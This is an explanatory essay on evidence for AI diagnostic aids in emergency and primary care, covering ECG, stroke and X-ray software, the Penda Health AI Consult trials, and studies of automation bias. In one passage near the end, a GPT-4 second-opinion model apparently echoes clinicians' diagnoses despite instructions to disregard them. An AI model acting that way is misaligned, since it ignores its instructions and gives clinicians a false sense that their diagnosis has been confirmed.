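An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads. When a clot blocks a coronary artery, the lack of blood to the heart muscle changes the shape of the tracing. The classic sign is a raised ST segment, the short stretch after the main spike. Under the standard criteria, clinicians call in a team to open the artery at once if the segment is raised by about a millimetre in two neighbouring leads, or somewhat more in certain leads.

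These criteria are quick to apply, but they ignore most of the tracing. None of the standard leads faces the back of the heart, so a blockage there may lower the ST segment in the front leads without raising it in any of the standard ones. In the first minutes of a blockage, the only change may be a tall, broad T wave, the wave after the ST segment. If the main spike is small, a half-millimetre rise in the ST segment can be large relative to the spike but still below the threshold. Patients like these may wait until the next day for an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries with dye) while heart muscle dies.

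Developers train a neural network on thousands of tracings from patients whose angiograms later showed whether an artery was blocked. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the angiograms, with no instruction to measure the ST segment, so it can use proportions and combinations of leads that the criteria leave out.

*International evaluation of an artificial intelligence-powered electrocardiogram model* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) compared a neural network that reads heart tracings with the standard criteria for detecting a blocked artery. The network's sensitivity was 81% and its specificity 94%, against 33% and 98% for the criteria. If 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain had a blocked artery, the network would find 40 of them and raise about 60 false alarms, while the criteria would find 16 and raise about 22. Some of the network's false alarms could bring in a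 surgical team at night unnecessarily.

But hospitals already have doctors who look beyond the criteria. ECG specialists in the same study found 73% of the blockages, or about 36 of the 50. How much the network would add to a specialist's reading depends on how many of the other 14 it catches, which can't be worked out from the two sensitivities. The network would probably help a junior doctor at night more than it would help a cardiologist.

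*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Taiwan that used the ECG more broadly, to predict death from any cause. The trial enrolled 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. In the intervention group, the physician received the software's report, with a warning if the tracing suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. That is about one death avoided for every 140 patients, although the confidence interval only just excluded no effect.

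The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk tracings, as would be expected if the warnings caused it. Among these patients, the hazard of death was 31% lower in the intervention group, which also received more intensive care. The reported fall in their cardiac deaths, from 2.4% to 0.2%, is too large to take at face value and must rest on few deaths. The warning alerted the physician that the patient was in danger, much as a ward monitor does, but it did not correct a particular diagnosis, and the physician still had to find the cause.

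### Stroke scans

Some strokes are caused by a clot in an artery large enough for doctors to pull the clot out with a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy. Stroke software checks for these clots on a CT angiogram, a scan of the brain's arteries. If it detects a possible blockage, it sends a message to the stroke team's phones within minutes, which may be before a radiologist has read the scan.

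*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the software's alerts at four stroke centres in the Houston area, which introduced them in random order. Across 243 patients, thrombectomy began about 11 minutes sooner after arrival once the alerts were running. The study found no clear difference in how many patients regained their independence, but it was far too small to settle that. The confidence interval ran from less than half the odds of independence to four times the odds.

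Starting treatment 11 minutes sooner is worthwhile. But the comparison included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so doctors had found every one of these blockages. The trial therefore could not measure how many strokes the software caught that doctors had missed.

The software may never be used on the strokes that emergency departments miss most often, those that cause dizziness. A doctor who attributes dizziness to an inner-ear problem has little reason to order a scan of the brain's arteries. Many of these strokes also come from smaller vessels, so there is no large blockage to find.

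### Chest X-rays in the emergency department

More than half of the patients admitted to emergency departments have a chest X-ray, and the radiologist's formal report can take hours. Until it arrives, the emergency doctor has to interpret the image alone. Software that reads the X-ray immediately could act as a backup during that time.

The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays* describes an Australian study of 200 emergency doctors, published in 2025. Each doctor worked through 18 written cases with X-rays, with and without a program that can identify up to 124 findings. Diagnostic accuracy was 5.9 percentage points higher with the program, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 17 cases. Decisions about what to do next improved by 3.2 points. Senior resident doctors, who are still some years from becoming consultants, gained the most, at 11.8 points.

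The smaller gain in decisions makes sense, because a doctor may give oxygen and antibiotics to a breathless, feverish patient even if they miss the pneumonia on the film. The gain in decisions is the more relevant figure for a backup. The doctors had one case at a time, with no interruptions, and knew they were in a study. They may therefore have missed less than usual without the program, or checked its suggestions more carefully than they would on a busy shift. The researchers call for studies in real departments.

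Some of the cases had normal X-rays, including cases of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that can kill within hours. Software that reads these X-rays accurately will find nothing wrong, so the doctor still has to remember that a normal X-ray doesn't rule out a clot.

The same images can also be difficult for both doctors and software. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites research on breast X-rays (mammograms) in which the lesions that radiologists found hard to diagnose were also hard for AI. On a chest X-ray, a faint shadow behind a rib could well be difficult for both too.

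### AI Consult in Nairobi

A language model can check the whole written record of a visit, including the patient's history and the treatment plan, whereas image-reading software checks one test. The fullest evidence on this use of language models comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then practice under supervision for a year, treat most of its patients, from babies with colds to adults with chest pain.

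In 2024 Penda gave its clinicians a language model that they could consult by clicking a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version, AI Consult, which runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

1. The clinician fills in a field of the record, such as the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to the next.
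2. The record sends everything typed so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of what deserves a warning.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical ones, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change anything.

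Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. An early version also gave red warnings for minor gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that threshold because clinicians would soon have started to ignore the warnings.

For the study, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Between late January and mid-April 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits and 49 without it handled 18,990. The software ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given.

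A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group each came from. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error. The table excludes the first month, which Penda had set aside for clinicians to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
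| --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. With errors this common, few can have been life-threatening, so the study is better evidence about the general quality of care than about emergencies.

When two physicians scored the same visit, they also agreed only a little more often than chance on whether the diagnosis was an error (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the raters didn't know which group each visit was in, their inconsistency is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

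A bigger weakness is that the panel judged the written record, and AI Consult changes how clinicians write. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. But the panel also found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group, which better writing can't easily explain.

### How clinicians learned to answer red warnings

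Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of some part of the visit still gave a red warning. At first this share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who couldn't, so those who could were resolving hardly more of the problems.

Penda then chose a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The tool reduced treatment errors by only 4% in the first month, but by 13% afterwards. Penda also made the software faster and refined its instructions during that month, so the improvement can't all be attributed to coaching. Still, this is rare evidence of a hospital or clinic raising r, the share of warnings that someone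 acts on in time, and of errors falling as it did so.

The share of visits in which the first check turned red also fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. They may also have learned to write notes that the software rated well, which doesn't necessarily mean they made fewer mistakes.

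The colours were informative. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last signal on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. So a clinician who took the green tick as proof of a correct diagnosis would have been wrong about one time in five.

### What happened to Penda's patients

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients are also imperfect judges of treatment. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8% against 12%), perhaps because they got the prescription they wanted.

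Penda's safety reports from the period include two deaths, which are the study's closest cases to time-critical diagnosis. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose clinician did not have the tool. AI Consult ran without showing the clinician its output, and it produced several red warnings advising a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level, whose clinician did have the tool. It recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red warnings were not appearing reliably in those early weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

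Korom and colleagues judge that both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the warnings. The infant's case shows that a correct warning can fail when no one responds to it. But the deaths are weak evidence that the software can pick out dangerous cases. Nearly half of all visits began with a red warning, so one before a death would not be surprising even if the warnings were no better than chance at identifying patients in danger. The content of the advice is more persuasive evidence, because it was specific and fitted the patients' symptoms.

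OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work there. An outside test with patients' outcomes as its main measure followed almost immediately.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which group the patient was in reviewed each reported event.

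Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

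The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 33 of 1,100 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |
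| Both clinics | 34 of 1,200 (2.8%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The tool helps at the first clinic and makes no difference at the second, but the combined figures make it look harmful. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, so the adjusted result is probably the better guide, though it is still compatible with no benefit.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was an optimistic effect to expect from on-screen advice. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

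As in the earlier study, the records looked better when clinicians used the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher when the clinician had used AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better clinical decision-making. The counts for particular conditions support that claim less well. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without it. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Neither difference was significant, but a tool that was catching many missed diagnoses should have raised at least the rate of new high blood pressure diagnoses.

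The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered 72% of these responses unjustified. These must include at least 484 of the 768 cases in which clinicians followed some or all of the advice, even if the physicians faulted all 232 in which clinicians ignored it. Much of the lost benefit seems to have come from clinicians following one suggestion and ignoring the rest.

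The trial provides little evidence about emergencies. It excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, and only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. Its follow-up call after 14 days could also have missed some of the cases where the tool helped most. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy whom Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, saw after the trial. He had a fever and a blocked nose, and she thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow warning to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If a clinician in the trial had sent such a child home, the follow-up call might have recorded only a cold that had cleared up.

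### Beating doctors on written notes

GPT-4o was not the strongest model available when these studies ended, and a stronger one might catch more. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, Science, 2026) is the best-known test of a stronger model in emergency medicine. It used a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

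The researchers used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Smithsonian magazine, they gave the model and two doctors each record as it stood at three stages of care, beginning with triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient. Other doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing whether the model or a doctor had made them. At triage, epocrates reports, the model gave the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two doctors.

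The test was more realistic than most because the researchers did not clean up the records first (Fortune, 2026). Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that the model works with the "messy real-world data of the emergency department" (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Such records are a better test than exam questions, in which someone has already chosen the relevant facts.

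But these scores don't show how many of the doctors' misses the model would have caught. The percentages correspond to 51 correct answers for the model and 42 for the better doctor, who therefore missed 34 patients. If the model was right about all 42 patients whom the doctor got right, it caught only 9 of the 34 misses, and c is 26%. If it caught all 34 misses, it was right about only 17 of the other patients, and c is 100%. The published scores are consistent with any value in this range, so finding c would require comparing the answers patient by patient.

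The doctors in the comparison were two internal medicine specialists who weren't treating the patients and, like the model, had only the written record, according to Developments Today's *AI’s Strongest Showing Came When the Stakes Were Highest*. An emergency doctor can see that a man is grey and sweating, press on his abdomen and ask when the pain began. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh points out in *AI in the Emergency Department* that the model never saw or examined anyone. The treating doctors may have missed fewer diagnoses than the two specialists did, and perhaps different ones.

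The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This is encouraging for departments where patients wait hours for a doctor, because an early suspicion of a heart attack could move someone up the queue. If a doctor would make the diagnosis ten minutes later anyway, the model saves ten minutes at most.

The scores also don't measure the harm a wrong suggestion can cause. Peter Brodeur says in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can name the right diagnosis and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. A model that listed aortic dissection for every patient with chest pain would include every true case among them, but it would also lead to unnecessary scans for many others. Harrison and the researchers both call for trials in real clinical settings.

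### The Swiss trial of an older diagnostic aid

Isabel Pro, an earlier program, suggests possible diagnoses when a doctor types in a patient's signs and symptoms. It was the most accurate program in a 2016 review of such software, with the right diagnosis among its suggestions in 89% of cases. Hautz and colleagues then tested it in their Swiss emergency departments in the DDX-BRO trial.

Four departments alternated between periods with and without the program Isabel, in a randomised order. All the patients had complaints with many possible explanations. During the Isabel periods, nurses reminded the resident doctor to consult it straight after examining the patient, and doctors did so for all but 40 of 559 patients.

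The main outcome combined death, unscheduled care, a changed diagnosis and an unexpected move to intensive care, any of which might be a sign of a poor first diagnosis. It occurred in 100 of 559 patients with Isabel and 119 of 645 without it, or 18% of each group. The adjusted odds were 4% lower with Isabel, and the confidence interval ran from 29% lower to 30% higher.

This outcome is an imprecise measure of diagnostic accuracy. Of the 219 patients who met it, 135 had sought unscheduled care, which people do for many reasons, including pain that persists after a correct diagnosis. A changed diagnosis, a more direct measure, occurred in 7% of patients with Isabel and 9% without it. This difference favours the program but could be due to chance. The trial therefore rules out a large improvement in the combined outcome, but not a useful reduction in wrong diagnoses.

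Hautz and colleagues offer a good explanation for the gap between the paper tests and the trial. A written case contains all the relevant facts, so a doctor can go wrong only by reasoning badly about them. In an emergency department, the doctor gathers the facts one at a time while looking after several patients, and is often interrupted. Many errors begin when nobody asks a relevant question or looks for a relevant sign, and Isabel could not supply the missing information.

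Residents in the departments also discussed every patient with a consultant before the patient left, so Isabel could help only with errors that both doctors would otherwise have missed. A small hospital with one doctor on duty might gain more from it.

The trial provides little evidence of how good a current language model's suggestions would be. Isabel had only the information that the resident chose to type in, whereas a language model can read the triage note, blood results and old letters, and may flag a finding that the resident overlooked. But it can't examine the patient, and the interruptions and the consultant's review would be the same. The patients in DDX-BRO had no immediately life-threatening condition on arrival, and only one was moved unexpectedly to intensive care, so the trial can't show whether either kind of program would catch emergencies.

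The AI Consult trial suggests that newer software faces these obstacles too. AI Consult read the record directly and needed no typing beyond the usual notes, yet the randomised trial found no clear benefit to patients. Isabel's history is a reason to expect less from the Boston scores than the headlines suggested, at least until someone tests such a model on patients in live emergency care.

### Counting the errors that doctor and model share

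Hospitals can learn without a large trial whether a model catches what their own doctors miss. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital record its clinicians' diagnoses before they see the model's, run the model on the same cases and compare both sets of diagnoses with an agreed correct answer. The hospital should then repeat the test with clinicians using the model, because a model given the clinician's answer first may simply repeat it.

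A comparison cited by Amoei and colleagues gives some reason for optimism about the result. On 2,133 written cases, models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from those of other models. But they also cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and an unusual presentation of a heart attack may be one of them.

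Their worked example, with invented figures, covers 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician makes 95 errors and the model makes 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases, but here both are wrong on 15. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This model would be rejected under that rule, because its shared errors are about twice the number expected.

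That threshold seems too strict. The model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so c could be as high as 84%, far better than anyone has established for a sepsis alert. The rule is also hard to apply. By their own calculation, even a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital could instead estimate c directly, and 95 clinician errors would be enough to estimate it to within about 8 percentage points.

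In the same table, the clinician and the model disagree in 140 cases where one is right and the other wrong. The model is right in 80 of them, or 57%, which is not much better than chance. A clinician who always ignored the model would make 95 errors, one who always deferred to it would make 75, and one who could always tell which was right would make only 15. Most of the possible benefit therefore depends on how well the clinician can judge the model's advice in each case. Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement to a second, independent clinician, but there may not be one at three in the morning, and a patient with a blocked artery can't wait long.

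## How reliance weakens a clinician's own check

A clinician can overlook a sick patient because an algorithm raised no warning. Psychologists call this an omission error. Following the algorithm's advice when it is wrong is a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Omission errors matter more for a backup. A nurse who goes to a patient after a false alarm can usually see within minutes that he is well, but when no alarm sounds, nothing prompts her to find the mistake. Patients the algorithm misses also depend entirely on the staff's own check. In the earlier sepsis example, the algorithm rescued 24 patients out of 1,000, so 24 extra misses among unflagged patients were enough to cancel the benefit.

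### What a silent monitor shows

Suppose a nurse finds a patient flushed and unusually quiet, and puts the chance of sepsis at 20%. The sepsis monitor has raised no warning. How much that should reassure her depends on how often the monitor misses sepsis. The table shows 100 such patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. Both columns assume a specificity of 83%, which the first Epic model had at Michigan. That model's sensitivity was 33%.

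| | Sensitivity 33% | Sensitivity 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis, no warning | 13 | 2 |
| No sepsis, no warning | 66 | 66 |
| Chance of sepsis if there is no warning | 17% | 3% |

The clinician's suspicion of sepsis should hardly change with the weaker monitor. The stronger one should lower her estimate to 3%, which is still a good reason to count the patient's breaths.

In practice, the lack of a warning should reassure her even less than this. The 33% is for whole hospital stays, so it includes patients who have no warning at 2 a.m. but will have one by 5 a.m. Her worry may also rest on something the algorithm has no data on, such as how the patient looks. The first Epic model was no better than guessing before clinicians had acted, so the lack of a warning at that stage should not have changed her estimate.

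A nurse will probably learn the opposite from everyday experience. At Michigan's rates, about 819 of every 1,000 patients have no warning, and 775 of those do not have sepsis. If she assumes that a patient without a warning does not have sepsis, she will be right 95% of the time. Nobody on a ward compares that with how often she would be right if she assumed that no patient had sepsis, which is 93% of the time.

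### When the software misses a case

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in the late 1990s. Some volunteers had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and others had only the instruments. The volunteers with the computer did worse at monitoring. They missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them. Volunteers in a simulator have less at stake than nurses, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it would be in a hospital.

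The most direct clinical evidence on omission comes from breast screening. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI for the study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Six weeks later, they read the same images with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. For these cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

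That is a loss of four or five cancers per reader. To offset it, readers would have had to find four or five more of the other 26 cancers in the set, which the program did mark. The loss would be much easier to offset with a program that missed only 10 cancers in 100. Readers would lose about 3 of those 10 and would need to find 3 more of the other 90.

The fall may not be entirely due to the program. All the readers worked without AI first, and they may have been less inclined to recall women in the second round for some other reason. On normal mammograms that the program had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, as would happen if they were calling fewer things suspicious in general. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such image, on which the program had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of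 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it without AI, and only two did with AI. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations a second on the missed cancers with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This difference is small next to a 32-point fall in sensitivity, which suggests that the readers looked at the images almost as actively as before but more readily dismissed what they saw. If so, telling clinicians to look carefully would not be enough to prevent omission errors.

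Nobody has run the same experiment with nurses and a ward monitor. The randomised trial of CONCERN provides indirect evidence, because its death count included any deaths caused by staff being less watchful when the icon was green. Deaths still fell, so if nurses were less watchful, the warnings prevented more deaths during the trial than this caused.

### When the advice is wrong

Commission errors are easier to study, because a researcher can plant a wrong answer and count how many clinicians accept it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had made. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of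 the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These alarming figures compare how radiologists performed with good and bad advice. As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without advice, so part of the gap reflects help from the correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated and had a high error rate, so the figures cannot carry over directly to practice. A real program that was wrong less often might do less harm in total, but radiologists might also trust it more and check each suggestion less carefully.

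Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called only 7 of 30 readings unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Each group had too few readers to show that experts are immune, and the experts in Dratsch's study were clearly affected.

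The largest experiment concerns acute respiratory failure, which is much closer to time-critical diagnosis than breast screening. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions, but fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from models the researchers had systematically biased.

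On these figures, the AI would help clinicians on average unless more than about one in five of its predictions were biased. But the average doesn't show which patients get the biased predictions. If a model is biased only for patients over 80, a hospital could record a small overall gain while those patients received worse diagnoses.

Language models have a similar effect. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial among physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with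 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the physicians did equally well on the rest, a 14-point fall overall implies a fall of about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so their scores presumably fell even further. Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

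A clinician can also reach the right diagnosis but still manage the patient according to a wrong AI estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging saw risk estimates that contradicted the correct answer. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. Studies that score only the diagnosis would miss this. In an emergency, a doctor might correctly suspect a heart attack but wait for a second blood test because the AI's risk score is low.

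### Does time pressure make it worse?

Findings conflict on whether clinicians rely more on AI when they are hurried. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this on 28 pathology staff, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a working AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

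The researchers counted a case of automation bias when a participant first placed the image on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or 7%, with 19 cases under a countdown and 19 without one. But the final estimates in these cases were less accurate with the countdown, off by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. Across all the images, participants also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time.

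With so few cases, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency. Some of the 38 reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure that. A countdown on one image also doesn't reproduce the pressure of a night shift well, because that pressure comes from everything else that needs doing.

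The 7% looks small next to Dratsch's results mainly because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. In Dratsch's main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. That share multiplied by the gap in accuracy is about 18% of all readings for the inexperienced radiologists and 11% for the most experienced. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies in which clinicians dropped a correct answer for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

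The older studies of time pressure that Rosbach and colleagues review also had mixed results. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended on automation more when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they depended on it less. In a study of AI predictions of students' performance, people short of time stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Time pressure had no clear effect, however, on how much a suggested price swayed shoppers.

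One possible explanation is that hurried people do whatever is quickest. They accept advice if checking it would take longer, but skip it and use their own judgement if they have to open a window and read a paragraph to get it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify, which fits this explanation. Seeing that a ward monitor shows no warning takes no time, while checking the patient takes several minutes. If the explanation is right, time pressure should therefore increase omission errors on a busy ward, even if it has little effect on how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

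### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy is to have clinicians commit to an opinion before seeing the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They built a version of GPT-4 that analysed a case, set its diagnoses beside the clinician's and commented on both. Seventy clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to write down their own answers before seeing it.

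Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Those who decided first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, and some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

The trial could not test the main purpose of deciding first, which is to protect clinicians when the AI's advice is wrong. The AI alone scored 87%, higher than the clinicians did unaided, and when advice is usually better than one's own opinion, being swayed by it is mostly an advantage. To measure the protection, researchers would have to plant errors in the advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, and vary whether clinicians decide before or after seeing it. Even in this trial, second opinions sometimes did harm. After clinicians saw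 the AI's analysis, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order in which the clinician and the model answered also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, compared with 3% when the model answered first. The model had been instructed to disregard the clinician's answer, but evidently did not always do so. A second opinion that copies the first is useless as a backup, and may be worse than none because the doctor will feel that the diagnosis has been confirmed. Developers could avoid this by running the analysis before the model receives the clinician's answer and hiding the result until the clinician has finished.

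Whether clinicians can decide first in an emergency depends on the task. In both groups, the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study spent more than ten minutes on each case, about as long as the Houston stroke alerts saved, but deciding first added only about a minute. For a heart tracing, the doctor could tick "blockage", "no blockage" or "unsure" before the software's reading appeared, which would take only a few seconds.

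Stroke software is different because its whole advantage is alerting the team before anyone has read the scan. Holding the alert until a radiologist had given an opinion would remove that advantage. A hospital could instead send positive results at once and withhold negative ones until someone had read the scan. Patients whose clots the software detected would lose no time, and radiologists would not see a negative result before forming their own opinion.

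Ward monitoring has no natural moment of decision because the screen is visible all night. A hospital could hide a patient's score until the nurse had charted a new set of vital signs and noted whether she was worried, while still letting warnings through. It could also remove green icons and ticks. These changes would directly target omission errors, but they are untested. A nurse who used low scores to choose which of twelve patients to skip would also lose that help.

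### Explanations, confidence ratings and training

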